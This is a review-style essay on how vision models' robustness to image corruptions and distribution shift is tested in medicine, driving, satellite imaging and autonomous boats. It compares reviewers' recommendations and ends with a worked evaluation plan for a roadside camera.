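Reviews of applied fields cover conditions that general benchmarks leave out, such as a change of hospital scanner. They also show that some researchers use "robustness" for problems unrelated to altered images. The best evidence comes from medicine, where reviewers have counted what researchers test and reported how much performance falls at a new hospital.

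### Eight meanings of robustness in healthcare

Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, asked what healthcare researchers want their models to be robust to. On 1 March 2023 they searched PubMed, IEEE Xplore and the Web of Science, and found 8,585 records, or 6,920 without duplicates. They rejected 6,201 based on title and abstract, added ten from other sources, assessed 729 in full and kept 274. They posted a protocol and reported who did the screening. Two reviewers independently screened 200 random records, then one screened the rest and a colleague checked 15% of the exclusions. Having two reviewers independently screen every record would have been safer, but the method is much better documented than in most robustness reviews.

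The review splits its 274 papers into 526 combinations of medical specialty, type of data, type of model and robustness concept. A paper that tests two types of model in the same way can therefore count twice, and the shares below are shares of combinations, not papers. The robustness concepts fall into eight groups.

| Concept | Medical example |
|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Rotation, blur or JPEG compression of a medical image |
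| Missing data | A COVID-19 detector that receives only some of its usual inputs |
| Label noise | Eye scans labelled by whether doctors treated the patient, not by diagnosis |
| Imbalanced data | COVID-19 records in which 11% of patients died and 89% survived |
| Feature extraction and selection | Measurements from ultrasound images that vary with the contrast setting |
| Model specification and learning | A diagnostic model whose results depend on settings chosen before training |
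| External data and domain shift | CT scans from another scanner model or at a different radiation dose |
| Adversarial attacks | Images of cancerous lesions that someone has altered to change the diagnosis |

Input changes were the most common concept, with 142 of the 526 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data was the least common, with 15 (3%). These figures are weak evidence about vision, because only 167 combinations (32%) used images directly. Another 84 used measurements that software had extracted from images, and most of the rest used genetic data, clinical records or signals such as heart traces. The count for input changes therefore includes problems like outliers in gene measurements.

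Among the combinations that used images directly, 22% dealt with adversarial attacks and 23% with label noise, or a little under 40 each. Attacks account for about 8% of all 526 combinations. Balendran and colleagues excluded papers that only proposed a new way to attack a model, so this low share doesn't show that healthcare researchers neglect attacks.

Several of the eight concepts fall outside robustness as computer-vision researchers usually test it. Label noise and imbalanced data, for example, mostly concern training, and Drenkow and colleagues left out papers about wrong training labels. But label noise also affects test scores. Experts may disagree about a scan, whereas few people would dispute that an ImageNet photograph shows a dog. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong, even a model that always gives the right diagnosis will score only 90%.

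Public datasets seem to influence what researchers test. Lung medicine, gynaecology and neurology make up 244 of the combinations, and Balendran and colleagues attribute this to easily available data, such as a public collection of 108,948 chest X-rays. They also concede that searching for "stability" or "reliability" might have found different studies. Their counts provide almost no information about foundation models. A further search in October 2024 found only two eligible studies of such models, both published after the main search.

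### A new hospital changes several things at once

Medical images differ between hospitals in ways that no ImageNet-C corruption imitates. *A Survey on Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (Niu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes performance losses when a model moves to another site, another kind of imaging or another scan sequence (the settings that determine how tissues appear in an MRI scan). These differences can be harder to see than ImageNet-C fog. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) describes shifts in real hospital and satellite collections as sometimes subtle, hard to identify and impossible to control.

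Medical researchers usually look for such problems through external validation. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that internal validation uses unseen cases from the same dataset as the training data, while external validation uses data from elsewhere. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, by Yu, Mohajer and Eng, is a systematic review of external validation studies. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, it covered 83 studies of 86 algorithms. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse, which the orthopaedic guide describes as a loss of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

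Another systematic review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reports external validation in only 31% of the studies it covers. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Apparently 17 of the 77, or 22%, lost more than 10%. This is close to the 24% above, although the two reviews may include some of the same studies. Neither figure covers the many models that nobody tested externally, and those could be worse.

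These losses are real, but their causes are unclear. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin photographs from clinics in the United States with others from Australia and New Zealand. The two sets differed in equipment, patients, the frequency of each disease and season. The study's mammograms also came from different countries and scanners.

A change in how common a disease is can lower accuracy even if the images look exactly the same. Suppose a model recognises 90% of patients with a disease and 70% of those without it. At a hospital where 80% of the patients have the disease, its accuracy is 86%:

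$$0.8\times 0.90+0.2\times 0.70=0.86.$$

At a hospital where only 20% have it, the same calculation gives 74%. Accuracy has fallen by 12 percentage points, but the model is exactly as good as before with both patients who have it and those who don't, so a new scanner would not explain any of the loss.

Many medical studies therefore report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, but it does depend on what share of cases are mild and hard to recognise. Hospitals with different scanners will often differ in that share too.

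A good external result is also hard to interpret. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-imaging model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% on another hospital's MRI scans. The new scanner may have made no difference, or it may have reduced accuracy while easier cases made up for the loss. To isolate the scanner's effect, researchers would have to scan the same patients on both machines, which is expensive and, for CT, exposes patients to a second dose of radiation.

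### Three faults of an eye camera

Simulation can isolate a cause, but it sacrifices realism. Ishihara and Matsumoto (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of ResNet, Swin-Transformer, and MLP-Mixer under Unique Distribution Shifts*, tested models that detect moderate or worse diabetic eye disease in fundus photographs (images of the back of the eye). The study used 35,126 photographs from the EyePACS collection, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing.

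They considered snow and similar corruptions a poor match for an eye camera, so they simulated three faults that occur in eye examinations: uneven or wrong exposure, blur, and dust on the lens. For dust, they added soft spots to the clean image $x$:

$$x'=x+\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_R(r_k/4,\sigma_k)\cdot o_k.$$

Each $G_R$ is a blurred spot whose size depends on $r_k$ and $\sigma_k$, and $o_k$ sets how much the spot changes the brightness. They tested the faults one at a time to see the effect of each, although their blur formula also adds random noise.

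The table shows the range of AUC across different sizes of each model. Swin is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor attention.

| Test images | Swin (4 sizes) | ResNet (3 sizes) | MLP-Mixer (2 sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.912–0.923 | 0.889–0.904 | 0.812–0.831 |
| Exposure fault | 0.871–0.887 | 0.834–0.849 | 0.725–0.753 |
| Blur | 0.881–0.918 | 0.821–0.860 | 0.785–0.812 |
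| Dust | 0.891–0.911 | 0.839–0.865 | 0.792–0.820 |

Swin did best under every fault. MLP-Mixer lost the least AUC to dust, between 0.011 and 0.019, but it still performed worst on dusty images. Larger versions of Swin and MLP-Mixer tended to lose less AUC than smaller ones, whereas larger ResNets tended to lose more. Calibration showed no consistent pattern across models.

All the photographs came from one collection, so this was not external validation. Ishihara and Matsumoto describe a random split but don't mention whether they kept images of a patient's two eyes in the same subset. If they didn't, the AUC on unaltered images may be too high. The experiment is good evidence that an exposure fault can reduce these models' performance, but it doesn't show how much performance would drop at another clinic.

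Results from ordinary photographs may not carry over to medical images either. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, attack training raised accuracy on corrupted images by less than one percentage point. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains on MedMNIST-C, which applies simulated corruptions to small medical images. On retinal scans, attack training raised balanced accuracy (the average over classes) on corrupted images from 27.7%, close to guessing among the four classes, to 60.9%. On clean scans it lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 72.6%. On tissue slides, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 45.8% on corrupted images and fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on clean ones.

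The images were only 32 pixels wide, and Mouton and colleagues did not try adding corruptions to the training data, which might have worked as well. They also say that tests on independently collected images would be useful. A hospital with a single well-maintained scanner might reasonably prefer the ordinary model.

### Driving and satellite images

At least one recent review on autonomous driving documents in detail how its papers were selected. For *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, Viktor (2026) searched four databases and found 2,143 records on sensors for autonomous vehicles. He removed 793 before screening, checked 1,350 titles and abstracts, read 273 papers in full and kept 65. The review follows PRISMA 2020 and gives reasons for the 208 papers excluded after full reading. But it has a single author, and he registered it only on 30 July 2026, three weeks before publication,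 so the registration isn't evidence that he fixed his methods in advance.

The 65 studies cover cameras, radar, laser scanners (lidar) and several other sensors. Viktor found that no sensor was best everywhere, because results depended on the hardware, dataset, range, weather and measure of success. Direct evidence was strongest for individual components and controlled degradation, and much weaker for what a vehicle should do when its sensing is poor, such as slowing down or relying on other sensors.

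He also points out that most driving datasets record difficult surroundings but not the condition of the sensor. Fog and a dirty lens can both make a camera's detections uncertain, but only the lens needs cleaning. An image benchmark that scores only the detections can't test whether a system can tell these two causes apart. Some datasets also describe rain only in words, without measuring how heavy it was.

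The review doesn't show how often researchers test each image change. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, come closer to answering this. They found 2,943 papers in Scopus and on a preprint server, ranked them by citations and date, and read down the list until ten studies in a row added no new kind of image change. This gave them 20 sources and 38 kinds of change.

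That stopping rule finds common changes quickly but easily misses rare ones. If one in 20 of the remaining papers contained a new change, the chance of finding none in ten papers in a row would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For example, the catalogue has no separate entry for rain, although Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier driving tests that simulated it. The catalogue is useful for choosing tests but is weak evidence of what the field neglects.

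Their own experiments used 32 of the 38 changes. They dropped some, such as large rotations, because even a person might not know how to steer from the altered image. They tested both the networks alone and the whole driving system in a simulator. The simulator test matters because a wrong answer on one frame may be harmless if the system corrects it on the next, while small errors in the same direction could take a car off the road. Every category of change exposed failures in both tests.

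Other driving studies add faults specific to a moving vehicle with several cameras. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird’s Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tests 33 models on ordinary corruptions, failed cameras and lost video frames. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that performance drops when hidden objects and bad weather occur together, and that it drops more for distant objects.

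The evidence on satellite and aerial images is thinner. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) combines a survey of noise and attacks in remote sensing with a new benchmark, and describes a surprising lack of comprehensive earlier work. It gives a useful overview but no counts like those for healthcare. The medical and driving reviews can't make up for the lack of evidence on industrial inspection, where a camera might have to find scratches on metal parts under factory lighting.

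### Corruptions chosen for boats

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, show what a benchmark for one particular use can look like. Their subject is the detection of ships and obstacles from boats that steer themselves. They took the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C and added ten:

- rain, drops on the lens or window, sun glare, and objects hidden from view
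- five pairs that often occur together on the water, such as rain with fog
- one random pair, chosen separately for each image

All 25 come in five severities. The water drops are the most elaborate, because for each pixel behind a drop, the program calculates how the water would bend the light and which part of the scene would appear there. Glare is simpler, a bright circle with four thin spikes near the top of a ship. Wang, Zhang and colleagues included glare partly because sunlight reflecting off water makes it stronger, but their simulation doesn't add a reflection on the water.

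They tested 13 detectors from four families, including several sizes of the popular YOLOv8. They used a version of the robustness score, which is the share of its clean-image performance that a model keeps on altered images, averaged over the five severities. This version replaces accuracy with mAP50, a measure of detection quality in which a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

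The table shows this score for the smallest YOLOv8 model on photographs from SeaShips, a collection of images taken from the shore. If two corruptions acted independently, the score for both together should be roughly the product of their separate scores.

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Product | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and drops | 57.0% | 98.3% | 56.0% | 40.5% |
| Frost and fog | 54.1% | 95.0% | 51.4% | 41.7% |
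| Noise and contrast | 76.1% | 57.0% | 43.4% | 52.2% |
| Rain and fog | 78.2% | 95.0% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| Glare and motion blur | 95.5% | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Drops alone were almost harmless, but drops and altered contrast together did far more damage than expected from their separate scores, while noise and altered contrast together did less. As in the tests of navigation systems, results for single corruptions did not reliably predict results for pairs.

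However, the ten new corruptions had little effect on the overall ranking. Ranking the detectors by their average on the 15 old corruptions and by their average on the ten new ones puts 75 of the 78 pairs of detectors in the same order. For a developer who wanted only the best average, ImageNet-C's corruptions would have been nearly enough.

The new tests are more useful for comparing models under particular conditions. The largest YOLOv8 and the largest RT-DETR, a transformer, have nearly equal averages over all 25 corruptions (85.4% and 84.6%). In simulated rain, however, YOLOv8 keeps 90.0% of its clean performance and RT-DETR only 75.5%. With drops on the lens and altered contrast, RT-DETR keeps 67.9% and YOLOv8 52.4%. YOLOv8 may therefore be the better choice for a rainy harbour, and RT-DETR for a boat whose lens is often wet in poor light.

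Wang, Zhang and colleagues also claim to have linked their scores to real-world failures. Lower scores went with missed ships, false detections and badly placed boxes, but these failures occurred on the simulated images. They acknowledge that they chose the corruptions partly by judgement and that the results still need to be compared with naturally degraded images. One of their three collections, of inland waterways, apparently has only 83 test photographs.

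### Which gaps recur?

Most of these fields are short of real degraded images. The eye-camera study, MedMNIST-C and the boat benchmark all rely on simulation, and the last two call for tests on real images. External validation in medicine uses real images, but it can't separate the causes of a drop in performance. No field seems to have many tests that are both realistic and able to isolate one cause.

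Researchers in several fields also rely on whatever data and tests are easy to obtain. Many study lungs because chest X-rays are publicly available, and work on ships reuses ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. Studies often neglect combined conditions, although the driving and boat studies have begun to test them. Papers also often lack a precise definition of robustness. Balendran and colleagues had to exclude papers that used the term too vaguely, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues write that a mathematical definition is still largely lacking.

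Drenkow and colleagues found that robustness research focuses heavily on classification. This is less of a problem in driving and shipping, where researchers routinely test detection because a vehicle has to know where things are. Medicine has the most trouble with uncertain labels and with differences in patients between hospitals. Driving research has to deal with failed sensors and with errors that build up over time, neither of which a test on separate photographs can show. Boats have to deal with glare and wet lenses, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that drones and self-driving cars may face similar problems.

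## What have reviewers recommended, and has practice changed?

Robustness tests need to match the conditions of each field, such as water on the lens for a boat or images from a new scanner for a hospital, but results can't be compared if every field designs its own tests. The two main reviews of corruption robustness both offer advice on this problem, with different priorities. Drenkow and colleagues warn against fitting methods to shared benchmarks, while Wang and colleagues are more concerned that researchers lack a common procedure.

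### The advice

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing, state the expected corruptions, their likelihood and severity, and the performance required | "Robust" has no agreed meaning | Drenkow and colleagues |
| Keep test corruptions out of training and validation | A good score may only show familiarity with the test | Drenkow and colleagues |
| Add tests made for the intended use | Methods may fit popular benchmarks too closely | Drenkow and colleagues |
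| Report the same measures on several benchmarks | Published results are incomplete and mostly cover ImageNet-C | Wang and colleagues |
| Test the robustness of every new model | Developers often measure only clean accuracy | Both |

Stating the required performance beforehand stops authors from choosing a definition of robustness that suits their results. In the earlier example of two sign-reading networks, one read 70% of foggy signs and the other 69%, but the second lost far less accuracy in fog. If the developers had announced that a network must read 70% of foggy signs, only the first would pass. Drenkow and colleagues suggest basing the standard on human performance, on reference models or on the needs of the application. These can lead to very different standards, because people make mistakes in thick fog and a network that matches them may still not be safe enough.

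Likelihood is the hardest item to supply. The review suggests estimating it from information recorded with the images, or from measurements such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio. That ratio compares an altered image with its clean original, which a photograph taken in real fog doesn't have, so weather records and camera settings are more practical.

The rule about training is that a network should not encounter the test corruptions until the final evaluation, so developers also can't use them to choose between versions. Many researchers already followed part of this rule by mid-2021. In 33 of the reviewed studies, they did not add known corruptions to the training images, although those images may have contained some corruptions anyway.

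Drenkow and colleagues also argue that if researchers work for gains of 1–3% on clean benchmarks, they should care just as much about losses of 10–30% from corruptions. This argument is strongest where corruptions are common or where mistakes on corrupted images are especially harmful. If fewer than about one image in 11 is corrupted, a gain of 2 percentage points on clean images prevents more mistakes than removing a 20-point loss on corrupted ones.

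### Where the recommendations conflict

A fixed benchmark lets researchers compare a network from 2019 with one from 2026. But they can also gradually select methods that suit its images, even if nobody trains on those images. Suppose 50 methods are equally robust in general, but their ImageNet-C scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point because each method suits some of the 15 corruptions better than others. The best of the 50 will on average score about 2.2 points above the mean. Researchers could report this as progress, although the method would be no better on other corruptions.

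A custom test avoids this problem, but two companies that test their cameras on different roads can't compare their scores, and a company that designs its own test can choose conditions that favour its product.

The two reviews differ mainly in emphasis. Researchers can overfit their methods to ImageNet-C and also report the results in ways that nobody can compare. Drenkow and colleagues call shared benchmarks indispensable but want custom tests as well. Using several benchmarks, as Wang and colleagues propose, also makes it harder to overfit a method to just one.

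Stating the expected corruptions conflicts more seriously with keeping them out of training. If developers know that a camera will encounter fog, they should normally train its network on foggy images. Leaving those images out to keep the test pure would make the camera work less well. Keeping the tested corruptions out of training makes sense for measuring how a network copes with conditions that its developers did not foresee. Drenkow and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that rare conditions are so varied that knowing about some of them is unlikely to be enough. Developers therefore need separate tests for expected and unexpected conditions, and only the unexpected ones need to be kept out of training entirely.

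### A common procedure for classifiers

Wang and colleagues released the code for their benchmark as a public evaluation framework, CorruptionBenchCV. It uses the same code for all four of its test sets and always takes AlexNet as the reference, which removes many of the differences that make published scores hard to compare.

The results also show why a single benchmark is not enough. The table lists three of the 24 networks trained only on the standard ImageNet dataset. The first three columns show mean corruption error, and the last shows mean flip rate. Lower scores are better.

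| Network | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ | ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2-L | 41.9 | 37.9 | 44.9 | 23.6 |
| MaxViT-L | 46.0 | 36.7 | 49.0 | 24.6 |
| VOLO-D5 | 42.9 | 45.1 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

MViTv2-L scores best of all 24 networks on ImageNet-C, MaxViT-L on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, and VOLO-D5 on the other two. A paper that used only ImageNet-C would show MViTv2-L and VOLO-D5 as nearly equal, although they are more than seven points apart on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$.

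The framework addresses inconsistent reporting well, but it doesn't replace a test made for a particular use. It covers only classification, weights every corruption equally, and uses simulated changes. All four sets also start from ImageNet's validation photographs, so a method that suits those photographs could have an advantage on every set.

### RobustSpring: accuracy and robustness on separate axes

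*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) extended this kind of testing to optical flow, stereo vision and scene flow, three tasks that had few robustness benchmarks. Stereo vision estimates depth from disparity, the difference in an object's position between two cameras' views. Scene flow combines optical flow and stereo vision to estimate motion in three dimensions.

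The images come from Spring, a benchmark of computer-generated stereo videos. Oei and colleagues applied 20 corruptions to its 1,000 pairs of test frames, which gave 20,000 altered pairs. They made 16 of the corruptions consistent over time, between cameras or with depth, as appropriate. The frost pattern, for example, stays coherent from frame to frame but differs between the two lenses, while snowflakes follow paths through the three-dimensional scene.

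Rain, snow and fog require the depth of each point. Spring keeps the correct answers for its test videos secret, so the researchers estimated depth $Z$ from a network's predicted disparity $d$:

$$Z=\frac{f_xB}{d},$$

where $f_x$ is the focal length and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. Errors in these estimates make the weather slightly less realistic, but using the correct answers could have revealed them to people taking the test.

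Each corruption has only one severity because the results for a single scene-flow model take up 2.1 terabytes. Developers upload a 0.05% sample of the data, which gives almost the same scores. To make the corruptions similar in strength, the researchers adjusted them using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They aimed for at least 0.7 for most corruptions but only 0.2 for noise, because SSIM reacts more strongly to noise than to blur. A small study of how people perceived the images supported these choices. Comparisons between noise and other corruptions still depend partly on the chosen SSIM targets, and a single severity can't show how quickly a model gets worse as corruption increases.

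The robustness measure compares a model's prediction for the clean images, $f(I)$, with its prediction for the corrupted ones, $f(I^c)$. For optical flow, the main version is the average distance between the two predictions over all pixels $i$ in the image area $\Omega$:

$$R^c_{\mathrm{EPE}}=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\|f_i(I)-f_i(I^c)\|.$$

Lower scores are better, but the formula does not use the correct answer. Suppose a point moves 10 pixels to the right. A model that predicts 10 pixels on the clean video and 12 on the corrupted one scores 2. A model that predicts 2 pixels on both gets a perfect score of 0, although it is wrong by 8 pixels. Oei and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately, using Spring's existing benchmark.

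They tested 17 models, nine of them for optical flow, and ranked the optical-flow models by average, by median and by the Schulze method. The average counts all 20 corruptions equally, the median limits the effect of extreme results, and the Schulze method treats the ranking under each corruption as a ballot. The table shows five of the nine optical-flow models.

| Model | Error on clean video (pixels) | Average change under corruption (pixels) | Rank by average | Rank by median | Rank by Schulze |
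|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| SPyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

FlowNet2 ranks eighth by average but third by median, because rain and snow account for about three quarters of its total. It would be a poor choice for an outdoor camera in a wet climate, but it had the best results under noise. SPyNet's predictions change less on average than RAFT's, even though its error on clean video is nearly three times as large, which is a good reason to keep accuracy and robustness separate. The paper says that no method excels at both, but SEA-RAFT has the lowest error on clean video and ranks first for robustness by all three ranking methods, although its average is only 0.02 pixels better than GMFlow's.

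Because raindrops move, a model that correctly tracks them would appear less stable on this measure than one that ignores them. To check how much this affected the scores, Oei and colleagues left out the pixels that rain had changed, about 90% of the image. The scores changed by at most 5%, so most of the measured instability does not come from tracking the drops.

The evidence that RobustSpring predicts performance in real conditions is much weaker. The researchers selected the noisiest 10% of frames from KITTI, a collection of real driving videos. Because these frames have no clean copies, the researchers compared each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the other frames, then adjusted for the model's normal performance. Models that were relatively robust to noise on RobustSpring were generally relatively robust on KITTI too. FlowFormer was an exception, possibly because its training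 data included KITTI.

This is encouraging for noise, but the comparison is only qualitative, and the noisy frames may also differ from the others in lighting or content. The comparison doesn't test rain or snow, which have the largest effect on the average. The paper's broader claim that RobustSpring indicates real-world robustness therefore goes beyond its evidence.

RobustSpring follows several of the reviewers' recommendations. It provides no corrupted training data, specifies the corruptions and their strength, and publishes a separate result for each corruption. A user can therefore ignore the rain results when choosing software for indoor robots, or give them more weight for driving. The benchmark doesn't estimate how often each corruption occurs in practice or set a minimum acceptable performance.

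### Two papers that propose new methods

Papers that propose new methods are a better check on whether ordinary practice has changed than new benchmarks, whose purpose is to test robustness. Two such papers from 2026 show quite different practices, but two examples can't show how common either practice is. Both concern models that adapt during use, an area where researchers already care about changed images, so they may give too favourable a picture of computer vision as a whole.

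In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) ask when an adapting network should request a correct label from a person. They test their method on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and on three other collections of unusual images. When the corruptions arrive in one continuous sequence and one image in every 64 is labelled, the method's average error is 53.3%, compared with 54.6% for an earlier method with the same number of labels.

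The paper reports each corruption separately, so readers can apply their own weights, but its main text doesn't give the severity and its main results don't include clean accuracy. The severity is probably five, because ETA, an older method in the comparison, has an error of 56.9%. In *RDumb*, Press and colleagues reported a similar error for ETA, 56.2% (an accuracy of 43.8%), on a sequence of the same 15 corruptions at severity five. If so, the results don't show how the paper's method performs in light fog or mild blur. Huzaifa and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume each batch has one dominant type of change, which is too simple for many real uses.

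In *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models*, Modi, Pathak and colleagues (2026) adapt a model to one image at a time by training a small network to imitate the model's internal features. Their main results cover 14 classification datasets and five segmentation tests. None of these tests uses simulated noise, blur or weather, even though the paper presents the method as a way to help models cope with unfamiliar real-world images. On four variants of ImageNet, including artistic renditions and sketches, the method raises CLIP's average accuracy from 57.1% to 66.9%. This gain is substantial, but it may not extend to conditions such as fog.

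Neither paper's main evaluation follows the full procedure proposed by Wang and colleagues, states how often the tested conditions occur, or sets a pass mark in advance. Robustness testing has spread to more tasks since 2021, but these papers provide no evidence that the more demanding parts of the advice have become routine.

### An evaluation plan for a roadside camera

Suppose a council puts a camera beside a narrow bridge. When a network recognises an approaching lorry or bus, a sign on the far side warns oncoming drivers. The numbers below are invented, and a real council would need to replace them with figures based on weather records, traffic counts and images from the site.

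The council writes the plan before it tests any model. A mistake has a weight of 1 in daylight, when drivers can usually see a lorry for themselves, and 3 in darkness or fog.

| Condition | Range covered | Vehicles per 1,000 | Cost of a mistake | Pass mark | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Dry, visibility over 200 m | 600 | 1 | 97% | 2,000 |
| Clear night | Dry, street lighting only | 200 | 3 | 94% | 1,000 |
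| Rain by day | 1–10 mm per hour | 100 | 1 | 94% | 1,000 |
| Rain at night | 1–10 mm per hour | 50 | 3 | 88% | 500 |
| Fog | Visibility 50–200 m | 30 | 3 | 85% | 400 |
| Dirty lens by day | 10–30% of the view covered | 20 | 1 | 85% | 400 |

If the fog or rain is heavier than this, the warning sign stays on and the plan requires no particular accuracy. The pass mark for fog is based on human performance. People recognise 90% of the vehicles in the foggy images, and the council accepts up to five percentage points less. The other marks are based on how many wrong or missing warnings the council will tolerate.

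A model passes if its accuracy is at least two standard errors above the mark. For 90% accuracy on 400 foggy images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{400}}=0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. This assumes independent images, so the council uses one image per vehicle and collects the foggy ones on at least 20 different days.

The developers may train on rain and fog from other roadside cameras. The test images all come from this camera, on days that the developers have not used for training or for choosing between versions. To test unexpected conditions, an outside tester also prepares 600 images with faults such as glare, a spider's web or a lens knocked out of focus. The council announces the pass mark of 70% but keeps the faults secret from the developers until the final test. The expected cost excludes these 600 images because nobody knows how often such faults will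 occur.

Before retraining the original network on vehicles, the developers also test it with the framework from Wang and colleagues so that it can be compared with other research. They publish its scores on all four benchmarks, broken down by corruption and severity where these apply, and name the exact weights. These scores have no pass mark because they measure performance on ImageNet photographs rather than on traffic at this bridge.

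The council's report on two models might look like this:

| Test | Requirement | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Clear night | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| Rain by day | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| Rain at night | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Fog | 85% | **80%, fails** | 90% |
| Dirty lens by day | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Undisclosed faults | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Expected cost per 1,000 vehicles | At most 70 | 59 | 63 |
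| Original network's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C | None | 46 | 52 |

The expected cost weights each model's error rates by the number of vehicles and the cost of a mistake in each condition. Model P has the lower expected cost and the better ImageNet-C score, but it fails in fog, so the council chooses model Q. The council will repeat the tests whenever it changes the camera, the network or the software that processes the images.

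P's lower expected cost is a reasonable argument for choosing it, but that advantage depends on an uncertain estimate of how common fog is. If fog affected about 43 vehicles per 1,000 instead of 30, with the other counts unchanged, the two models would have equal expected costs. One unusually foggy winter could cause that increase.
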